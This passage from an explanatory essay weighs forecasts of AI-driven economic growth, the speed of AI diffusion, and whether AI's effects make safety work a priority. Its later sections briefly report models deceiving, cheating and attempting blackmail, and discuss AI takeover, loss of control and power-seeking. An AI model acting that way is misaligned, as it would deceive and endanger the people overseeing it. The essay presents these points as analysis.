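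Jones and Tonetti calculate a single number for the strength of the whole feedback loop. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. The number is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but the weak links would delay this for well over a century. A small error in the inputs could push the slow version past 1, although growth would still be modest for decades.

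Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last few per cent of tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In the slow version, nobody could tell from the first 75 years of growth figures which of these futures was coming.

### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

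The main objections concern what the model assumes about AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to the January version, Coey notes that a growth economist would have recognised the model's building blocks ten years ago. He finds Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth very reasonable but thinks several features of the model could make it too pessimistic about the future.

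- New ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the tasks that were holding them back.
- The model has only one stock of ideas. It can't represent AI research that mostly speeds up further AI research, which is central to Davidson and colleagues' argument.
- The numbers that govern research come from the past. AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries or choose better experiments, which would change those numbers.
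- Digital workers could grow in number through investment of their own, instead of being one more kind of slowly improving machine.
- People and machines often do a task together. Better machines could then make people more productive at the bottleneck, without replacing them.

The point about incentives is strong, because the cost of a bottleneck rises as everything around it gets cheaper. But firms have long had good reasons to automate expensive work such as building houses and caring for elderly people, and they have had limited success. Digital workers would change the model less than Coey suggests, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely within a task. Adding digital workers helps only if they are good at the tasks that existing machines do badly. Coey also acknowledges that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a better model.

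Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may still do for several decades, such as helping someone with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to let AI outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the elasticity hardly matters once the weak links no longer involve human labour.

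Jones and Tonetti's data sources end between 2017 and 2023, so they miss most of the recent progress in AI. That is a good reason to doubt that automation will continue at its historical pace. But the evidence for faster automation comes mostly from cognitive tasks, and Bayesian Investor asserts without argument that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Even if robots were good enough by 2030, Denain and Rivière's production estimates suggest that manufacturers would need years to build enough of them to change the whole economy.

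The elasticity, σ, would still matter. If electricity or land became the bottleneck, σ would determine how much a shortage of it held back everything else. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy after 2030. Even with those limits, removing human labour as a constraint would be an enormous change.

### The forecasts on one scale

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu produced one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Liang (2026) explains his method in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese commentary on the debate. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks he estimated AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4%. The result is a total productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

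Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data behind these choices. With different figures, they calculated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as large. Similar methods gave very different results, which is a reason to put little weight on either number.

Epoch AI's GATE model is near the other end of the range. In it, investment in computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. Users can change the assumptions, so the model is better for comparing scenarios than for making a single forecast. Jones and Tonetti list it among work that raises the possibility of explosive growth.

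In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) take a middle position. They are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but think growth above 10% is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast. They also recommend thinking about future incomes, because growth rates are easy to misjudge. Growth of 4.7% would double income in 15 years, while 16.6% would make it ten times as large.

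The table follows this advice by converting each estimate into its effect over ten years, compared with ordinary growth of 2%.

| Estimate | Percentage points added to annual growth | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, for the decade from 2024 | Less than 0.1 | Less than 1% higher |
| Jones and Tonetti's slow version, average to 2060 | About 0.3 | About 3% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel, for the same decade as Acemoglu | 0.7 | About 7% higher |
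| Moll and Imas's baseline | 2 to 3 | 21% to 34% higher |
| Jones and Tonetti's fast version, in 2040 | 11 | 2.8 times as large |
| Explosive growth, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model and GATE | 28 or more | At least 11 times as large |

The rows show answers to different questions. Acemoglu asked what the AI of the early 2020s would save on existing tasks. He left out any acceleration of research, so his estimate doesn't test what automated research would do, and AI has improved so much since then that it is also a poor guide to the next decade. Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would happen if AI could replace most human labour, so their result doesn't contradict his.

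### Which assumptions cause the disagreement?

According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), economists and people in the AI industry still disagree widely, even when they have an incentive to agree. In the models, most of the disagreement comes from three assumptions: how much weak links limit growth, how quickly automation spreads, and whether people must always do some essential task.

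Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the weak links with σ, which is lower when it is harder to replace one input with another. They used 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor reports that a later draft uses 0.2. The history of computing is some evidence for a low value. Computing equipment has become much better and cheaper, yet it still accounts for only about 3% to 4.5% of US income. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

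But σ may not be constant. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of computer vision, models a related elasticity, between AI and labour, that falls from above 1 to below 1 as automation spreads. If σ falls in the same way, AI's early gains could be easier to get than Jones and Tonetti's model implies, and its later gains harder.

A very low σ also means that output falls drastically if even a small share of tasks becomes much less productive. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites Jones and Tonetti's example of tasks worth 1% of GDP. Making them ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68% if σ is 0.2 in their formula.

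This is believable for the first hours of a power cut, but people usually find ways around a shortage that lasts for years. When Germany lost its Russian pipeline gas in 2022, its economy did not collapse, because it bought gas elsewhere, switched fuels and imported some products it had previously made. So σ is probably higher over decades than over weeks, which would make the long-run gains from AI larger than a σ of 0.2 suggests. However, computing's small share of income is evidence that the weak links do not simply disappear with time.

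The pace of automation explains most of the difference between Jones and Tonetti's projections, since both use the same σ. Davidson and colleagues also make their result conditional on this pace. The historical data are least helpful for estimating it, because they describe machines that each did one kind of task. A general-purpose AI could learn many tasks at once, but it might also get through the easy ones quickly and then slow down.

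If people always have to do some essential task, this would greatly limit growth in the distant future but limit it less this century. Suppose AI and robots became infinitely productive at tasks worth 95% of GDP, and σ was 0.3. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise 3.6-fold. If all the people and equipment from those tasks could move to the remaining 5%, output would rise about 72-fold. Spread over 30 years, that would be average growth of about 15% a year. Real people and equipment could not move so freely, but a permanent human bottleneck is compatible with a generation of very fast growth.

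Moll and Imas add conditions for much faster growth that are easy to miss in simple models. People must keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, customers must be able to buy the extra output, firms must want to invest enough to produce it, and cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. Moll and Imas have also bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The case for weak links will look very poor if they lose. A win will count against the six-year singularity only if someone has fully automated software research well before 2033.

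## How long would the gains take to spread?

Premise 4 is that AI's gains will spread from the first working versions into everyday use. Economists call this diffusion, and for earlier general-purpose technologies it took decades. An article in an IMF magazine (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought real gains only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

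### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. They call it "normal technology", but they don't mean that its effects will be small, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. In their April 2025 essay, they argue that transformative effects will take decades because a new capability has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limits. The table follows Narayanan's slides.

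| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | A language model | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Turning an impressive model into a reliable tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Learning how to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changing organisations, laws and habits |

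Products can perform worse in practice than in tests. *Lab vs. Life*, an article on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes the essay's account of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Slow adoption can also delay invention. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after only a few hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to drive on real roads to collect the data for the next.

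Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later restated their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stressing that it does not depend on AI progress stalling. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. They also distinguish diffusion from deployment, which only makes a product available. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

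This is good evidence that access is not enough. But use of those models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically, so a single product change can sometimes change a habit that looked fixed. Institutions may be harder to change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems this causes have become obvious.

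Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion applies to AI's economic effects, not to its misuse. In May 2026 they noted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

### How factories adopted electricity

The usual historical comparison is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners often built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short, and the shafts had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use.

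Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882. Factory owners who bought electric motors usually replaced the steam engine with a single motor, or with one for each group of machines, and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but barely changed how people worked. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But getting the full benefit required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money. Around 1920, motors came to supply half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. David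 calculated that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration, though other improvements in factory management were spreading at the same time.

Some of the causes of this delay apply to AI much more than others.

| Cause of the delay | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Owners waited until old buildings and engines wore out | Not much for office work, because AI runs on computers that firms already have. It applies more to robots. |
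| Electricity was expensive at first | Partly. AI needs new data centres, but the cost of a given ability falls quickly. |
| The largest gains required a new layout | Yes. Firms have to decide which work AI does, who checks it and who answers for its mistakes. |
| Managers and engineers had to learn new methods | Yes, although AI can teach people and do some of the work itself. |

AI also enters a more regulated economy than the electric motor did. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps that AI is good at, so when a step is still slow, the cause is often a rule or other outside constraint.

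### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is more like smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread widely within years. Software can reach millions of people without new factories. Another Second Thoughts article, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), says the web quickly became a household name because people already had computers and modems. AI starts with an even bigger advantage, since most people in rich countries carry a device that can run a chatbot.

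People can adopt a technology quickly without producing much more. Smartphones spread across the United States between 2007 and 2019, but output per hour grew by only 1.5% a year over that period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

A better reason to expect the gains to spread quickly is that AI could help with its own adoption. "Lab vs. Life" suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies. An AI agent that could read a firm's manuals, operate its old software and ask staff about unusual cases would require far less redesign than an electric motor did. The software company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its code review within a year. But AI companies have had to send engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that in 2025 adopting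 AI still took a lot of human help. And even a very capable agent cannot decide who is legally responsible for its mistakes.

New firms could also replace slow ones. "Lab vs. Life" compares this to Uber, which ignored taxi laws and grew anyway, and adds that countries with few regulations might overtake more cautious ones. Such replacement seems likely in software or advertising, where customers can easily switch, but less likely for hospitals, schools and tax offices, which together make up a large part of a modern economy.

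Competition between countries also adds pressure to adopt AI quickly. The LessWrong critique says that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while their adversaries build up offensive capabilities. A government that fears falling behind can pay for data centres and order its army to use AI, but it has much less control over how quickly a dentist or a building firm changes its routine.

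The critique also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main point is that a slow transformation can still be larger than any before it. If so, slow diffusion would delay the transformation without refuting the argument that AI might matter more than earlier technologies.

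### How much are people using AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), but the question then covered only the production of goods and services. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened it to any business function, so the older and newer figures are not comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

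If the share kept rising by the same number of points each year, half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% to half of factory power. But this comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did, while a firm counts as using AI if one employee asked a chatbot to draft an advertisement.

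Surveys that ask how extensively firms and workers use AI show much more limited adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. In most of those occupations, though, fewer than half do, and people who do similar work differ greatly in how much they use it.

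Estimates of AI adoption vary widely enough to support very different conclusions. TechInformed discusses two US estimates, 18% of firms and 78% when weighted by employment, and attributes part of the gap to large firms adopting first. But when Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%, so most of the gap must come from differences in whom the surveys ask and what they count as use.

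### Is AI raising productivity?

US output per hour has grown faster in this decade than in the last one. The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
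| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%. Growth since 2019 has been almost exactly equal to the average of the past eighty years.

It is hard to tell how much of this growth AI caused. Researchers linked to the St. Louis Fed asked workers how much time generative AI saved them. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that the savings were 1.6% of all US work hours, enough to have raised labour productivity by about 1.3% since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. That would be roughly half a percentage point a year, which is a lot for such a new technology. However, people sometimes misjudge how much time they save, and someone who finishes a report early may not produce anything else that day.

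Executives see less of an effect. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and others, found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, in both the US and Europe, but did not establish that AI was the cause. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026), by Çakır Melek and Miller, found a similar link, but calculated that AI adoption explained little of the change in total US productivity growth. A small group of industries accounted for most of the gains.

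Forecasts differ even more. BMO Economics reports that the Congressional Budget Office assumes generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Researchers at Anthropic, which has an interest in a high number, estimated that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, and later reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2.

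### Spending on data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Five large technology companies invested $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.3% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. GDP includes this spending when the companies build data centres, whether or not anyone later uses them well.

Suppose companies spend an extra $100 billion on data centres, $60 billion of it on imported chips. GDP counts only what a country produces, so it rises by the other $40 billion. If the domestic work takes few hours of labour, output per hour rises too, although no office, shop or hospital has become more efficient. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a comment from a fund manager, suggests that this may account for much of the recent improvement in productivity. The import share is difficult to measure. Axios quotes Federal Reserve Board economists who point out that the national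 accounts have no separate line for AI.

Total factor productivity is a better guide here, because it adjusts for the equipment workers have. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that the bank's index of total factor productivity has grown only modestly in recent years, while labour productivity has grown solidly. This pattern fits an investment boom better than a broad improvement in how people work. The pattern could still change, and the San Francisco Fed adds that economists recognised the 1990s productivity surge only once it was well under way.

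### Why does daily life look much the same?

In 2026 Noah Smith and the writer Ruxandra Teslo both remarked that the world seemed to have changed little, given what AI could do. People still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay. Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, and Smith also considers that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns.

One simpler explanation is that the most capable systems are very new. Most firms have had less than a year to reorganise their work around models that can do a day's work, while factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor.

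Another is that large improvements to a small part of the working week save little time overall. If AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take up 2% of their time, it saves them 1.6% of their hours, the same share as in the St. Louis survey, or about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week.

Jobs may also be harder to replace than the tasks that make them up. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan shows in his slides that forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades, and he suggests that the reason isn't a particular skill at which radiologists beat AI. Wider employment figures show little disruption so far. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms in the Census survey of winter 2025–26 said AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases.

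So the puzzle is weaker evidence against large effects than it first appears. Someone who judged electricity by factory productivity in 1900 would have badly underestimated it. But many other technologies started out disappointing and stayed that way, so slow progress now is not a sign of a surge later.

### What each side would expect next

Narayanan and Kapoor say the world in 2027 will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, which makes their view hard to test beyond the next few years. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that any error would probably be large.

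A rapid rise in productivity would be strong evidence against the view that the gains will spread slowly. Continued slow growth would be weaker evidence against that view's critics, because many of them also expect a delay. The table lists some signs that would help to distinguish the two views by about 2030.

| What to watch | If AI spreads like earlier technologies | If AI spreads much faster |
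|---|---|---|
| Use at work | Most firms use AI, but for a small share of their work | AI does a large share of office work, often without help |
| Productivity | Output per hour grows by 2% to 3% a year | Growth stays well above 3%, and total factor productivity also accelerates |
| Industries | A few industries account for most of the gains | Gains reach health care, construction and government |
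| Competition | Established firms gradually add AI | Firms built around AI take many of their customers |

The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. They made that forecast by early 2026, so they had not seen most of that year's advances.

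## Does the size of AI's effects make AI safety a priority?

Even if AI changes the world more than electricity did, it doesn't follow that anyone should work on AI safety. That conclusion needs a further argument, and Qureshi gives a detailed version for 80,000 Hours. Qureshi argues that AI may transform the world, that the outcome depends partly on early choices, that some of the bad outcomes would be permanent, and that few people are working to prevent them, so extra work is unusually valuable.

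The stakes are so high because some possible outcomes are permanent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that intelligence drives progress supports some steps of the case for prioritizing AI safety much better than others.

| Step | Support from the argument about progress | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI may transform the world | Strong, since this is its conclusion | Nothing |
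| The outcome depends partly on early choices | None | Evidence that people can foresee and change long-run effects |
| Some bad outcomes would be permanent | Partial, because faster research could produce worse weapons | Evidence that AI could escape control, or that a bad regime could last |
| Few people work on preventing them | None | Counts of people and money |
| Extra work is unusually valuable | None | Evidence that the work reduces the risk |

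Nobody can measure how likely the permanent outcomes are, so people mostly rely on expert opinion. Qureshi cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. These estimates are too far apart to establish much about the risk, and they were made before most of the recent progress in AI.

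### How could faster progress be dangerous?

Research that produces better medicines and materials can also produce better weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s because of nuclear weapons. They worry that AI could bring engineered diseases, far larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of insect-sized armed drones. They estimate that one such drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.

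Defences would improve too, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, so much depends on whether defences or new means of attack come first. AI's largest gains so far have been in mathematics and software, which suggests that attacks on computers and encryption will arrive before new physical weapons, which someone has to build. Biological attacks are a worrying exception to the usual bottlenecks, because someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't need the trials and regulatory approval that a new vaccine does.

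Institutions would also have less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls about three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

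The danger of faster progress is that technology would speed up while elections, treaties and human thought would not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. This part of the case for AI safety is therefore stronger if governments adopt AI slowly, as long as dangerous technologies spread quickly. AI advisers might help leaders keep up, but leaders would have to trust them first.

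The third link between progress and danger is that people would give AI important jobs. Qureshi argues that AI with harmful aims would be more likely to gather the resources to disempower people if it already held crucial roles in the economy. Rapid progress helps explain why companies and governments would hand over those roles, since a rival that used AI would otherwise outperform them, but it does not show that the AI would have harmful aims.

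In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that there is a real risk of AI seeking power, but that this outcome is not inevitable. He doesn't expect AI to simply do as it is told, because developers have already seen models deceive, cheat and attempt blackmail, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave badly elsewhere. But he thinks the argument for inevitability relies on a vague theory about incentives, and that real models are much stranger than single-minded pursuers of one goal. He thinks the odds of overcoming the risk are good if people act carefully. This is a sensible reading of mixed evidence, though Amodei runs a company that builds such models and has an interest in believing that careful developers can succeed.

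Amodei asks readers to imagine that his "country of geniuses" suddenly appeared, with 50 million people working ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would worry about what the newcomers wanted, and also that terrorists might use them to cause destruction or a dictator might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world so fast that it became unstable.

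MacAskill and Moorhouse give a longer list of what they call "grand challenges", developments that could greatly affect the value of present and future life, depending on how people handle them. The list includes AI takeover, new weapons and extreme concentrations of power, as well as the questions of whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and who may claim resources in space. They argue against the common view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its developers intend. Even if that problem were solved, a perfectly obedient AI could make a dictator much more powerful.

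### Can people today affect the long-run outcome?

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Ben Garfinkel accepted that AI would probably be one of the most transformative technologies ever, and that effects on future generations matter a great deal. But he argued that these two claims don't show that working on AI is a good way to improve the future. The steam engine, electricity and steel also changed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything people could have done early on that would foreseeably have made their effects better today. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well might have had very little power over how it turned out.

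On this view, whether AI safety is a priority depends on leverage. The outcome must be able to go either way, people must know which way is better, and the result must last.

Early choices about electricity sometimes did last. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. The two halves of Japan still use different frequencies, and this made it harder to send power east after the 2011 earthquake. But even though the choice lasted, it gave the buyers little leverage over the future, because they had no reason to foresee that problem and the choice had only a small effect on Japan's development.

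One reply is that AI could make some outcomes last far longer than they have in the past, which researchers call lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can change sides, whereas an automated army might never do so. AI could also watch for dissent and preserve a regime's values by copying them exactly, much as printed constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a similar reason for trying to influence AI's goals early, because a smarter-than-human AI might be better than people at preserving its goals.

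Garfinkel had doubts about lock-in because few human choices, apart from the major religions, have shaped the world for thousands of years, and because it is hard to know what would still be good in a very different future. Automated armies would weaken the first doubt by removing one of the main reasons past regimes fell. Other reasons would remain, such as foreign rivals, quarrels between leaders and equipment that breaks down.

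The second doubt is a much weaker objection to preventing anyone from locking in their values than to trying to lock in a particular set, because prevention only requires thinking that future people should be able to correct mistakes. Prevention also seems more achievable, since most people would lose out if a small group took permanent control.

Even if lock-in is possible, today's work might make little difference if more capable AI could do it better later. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for this reason, but argue that some opportunities to act will disappear. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous gain to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country had won, it would no longer have this reason to agree. However, a promise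 made now would be useful only if the winner could not easily break it.

Loss of control is a better reply to Garfinkel than lock-in because it meets more of his conditions. If AI took power from people or killed them all, and this was permanent, nearly everyone would agree that the result was bad. Garfinkel found it fairly plausible that people would eventually hand so much responsibility to machines that they could not take it back. His main doubt was about timing, because people in 2018 could do little about how the handover went if it took a thousand years.

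The argument about progress does help here, because if AI takes over most research within a few decades, people working now will train the systems involved and write the rules for them. Safety researchers can also test their methods on models that already misbehave, whereas much of the writing Garfinkel criticised used thought experiments, such as an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It is still uncertain whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones.

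In a July 2020 interview, Garfinkel still supported expanding work on AI risk (80,000 Hours, 2020). He thought no cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future, but that AI safety and governance looked much more promising than most.

### Serious risk without an economic boom

The size of AI's economic effects and the size of its risks are separate questions. Charles Jones expects weak links to slow AI's benefits but thinks they may speed up its risks. Faster growth requires improving nearly every essential task, but breaking just one can do great damage. An AI that was excellent at software and useless at everything else might add little to growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

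The damage from this would depend on how quickly people could repair the link. A bank can restore its records from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus once it starts to spread. Jones's point is therefore most convincing for harms that spread or can't be undone.

Qureshi also says that serious risk does not require a broad transformation. An AI that was good only at biotechnology could help someone make a dangerous disease, and a deceptive AI could undermine people even if most jobs had not changed. Slow growth is therefore only weak evidence of safety. Qureshi does think a smaller or slower transformation would suggest lower risks and give people more time to adapt.

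Garfinkel warned in the talk that if a community stays equally worried about AI while its reasons keep changing, it may be looking for ways to justify a conclusion it has already reached. Having several arguments for a conclusion is not suspicious in itself, but each needs its own support. If the economy grows slowly, supporters of AI safety who turn to arguments about misuse or deception will need good evidence for them.

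Jones has also made a case for spending on safety that gives no weight to future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million when deciding, for instance, how safe to make a road. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP each year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

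These figures are upper limits because they assume that the spending removes the whole risk. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) suggested that spending $100 billion a year would be easy to justify. Over 20 years, that would cost about $6,000 per American. At $10 million a life, the spending would be worthwhile if it cut each American's risk of death by about 0.06 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.94%.

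That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether the money could achieve it, and Jones admitted that he did not know what it should pay for. His calculation makes a strong case for finding out, but a much weaker one for spending $100 billion next year on a field that might not have enough good projects.

### Could society rely on resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that powerful technologies can have unpredictable and harmful effects, but they would address the risks differently. In their 2025 restatement, they argue that both benefits and harms occur when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They expect AI to spread slowly, which would give companies, regulators and the public many chances to intervene. They also think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve.

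Their main recommendation is resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm from any source. For AI misuse, this could include repairing software faster, watching for new diseases and keeping backups of essential systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. It calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so the protection disappears if one company's model leaks or a foreign developer catches up.

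The education researcher Stephen Downes summarises their other reasons for avoiding extraordinary government action. Such action restricts people because of harms that may never happen, limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal processes of government. These are real drawbacks, but waiting for a harm to happen is a poor policy if the first case could kill millions of people.

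The major objection Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is that resilience requires action from far more people. A government can regulate a few AI companies more easily than it can persuade every hospital and water company to improve its defences. They reply that governments that fail to invest in resilience may later have to adopt more burdensome and less effective measures.

Resilience is a very good answer to attacks that people can survive and learn from. It is less reassuring when a company uses AI privately for its own research, because outsiders might have no chance to intervene before the system becomes much more capable.

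In his slides, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Spreading AI widely would help defenders find faults in software and detect attacks, but it would also put AI into more of the important roles where, according to Qureshi, harmful aims would be most dangerous. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends largely on how hard AI is to control.

The two approaches overlap in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend monitoring for disease and stockpiling protective equipment, measures that Narayanan and Kapoor could also support. So people who disagree about whether AI will ever try to take over can still agree on much of the work against misuse.

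### Does preventing extinction have astronomical value?

Many arguments for prioritising existential risk depend on how long humanity might survive. If it could survive for millions of years, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk might seem to matter more than anything else. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this reasoning conflicts with the common belief that the risk is very high.

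In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value and every century carries the same risk. The table shows what would happen if people removed all of this century's risk but left later risks unchanged.

| Risk of extinction | Expected centuries of survival | If this century's risk were zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% every century | 4 | 5 | 1 |
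| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |

If the risk never falls, making one century perfectly safe is worth only one extra century, whether the usual risk is 1% or 20%. When the risk is high, something else will probably end humanity soon afterwards. The last row shows the usual reply, that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad accepts that this would make a safe century enormously valuable again, but thinks supporters of this view have not given good enough reasons to expect such a large and lasting fall in risk.

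AI might eventually reduce the risk of catastrophe to almost nothing, for instance by making governments wiser or by helping people settle other planets. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk for many years first. Nobody has shown that it would then fall to almost nothing, so Thorstad is right that people cannot assume it will.

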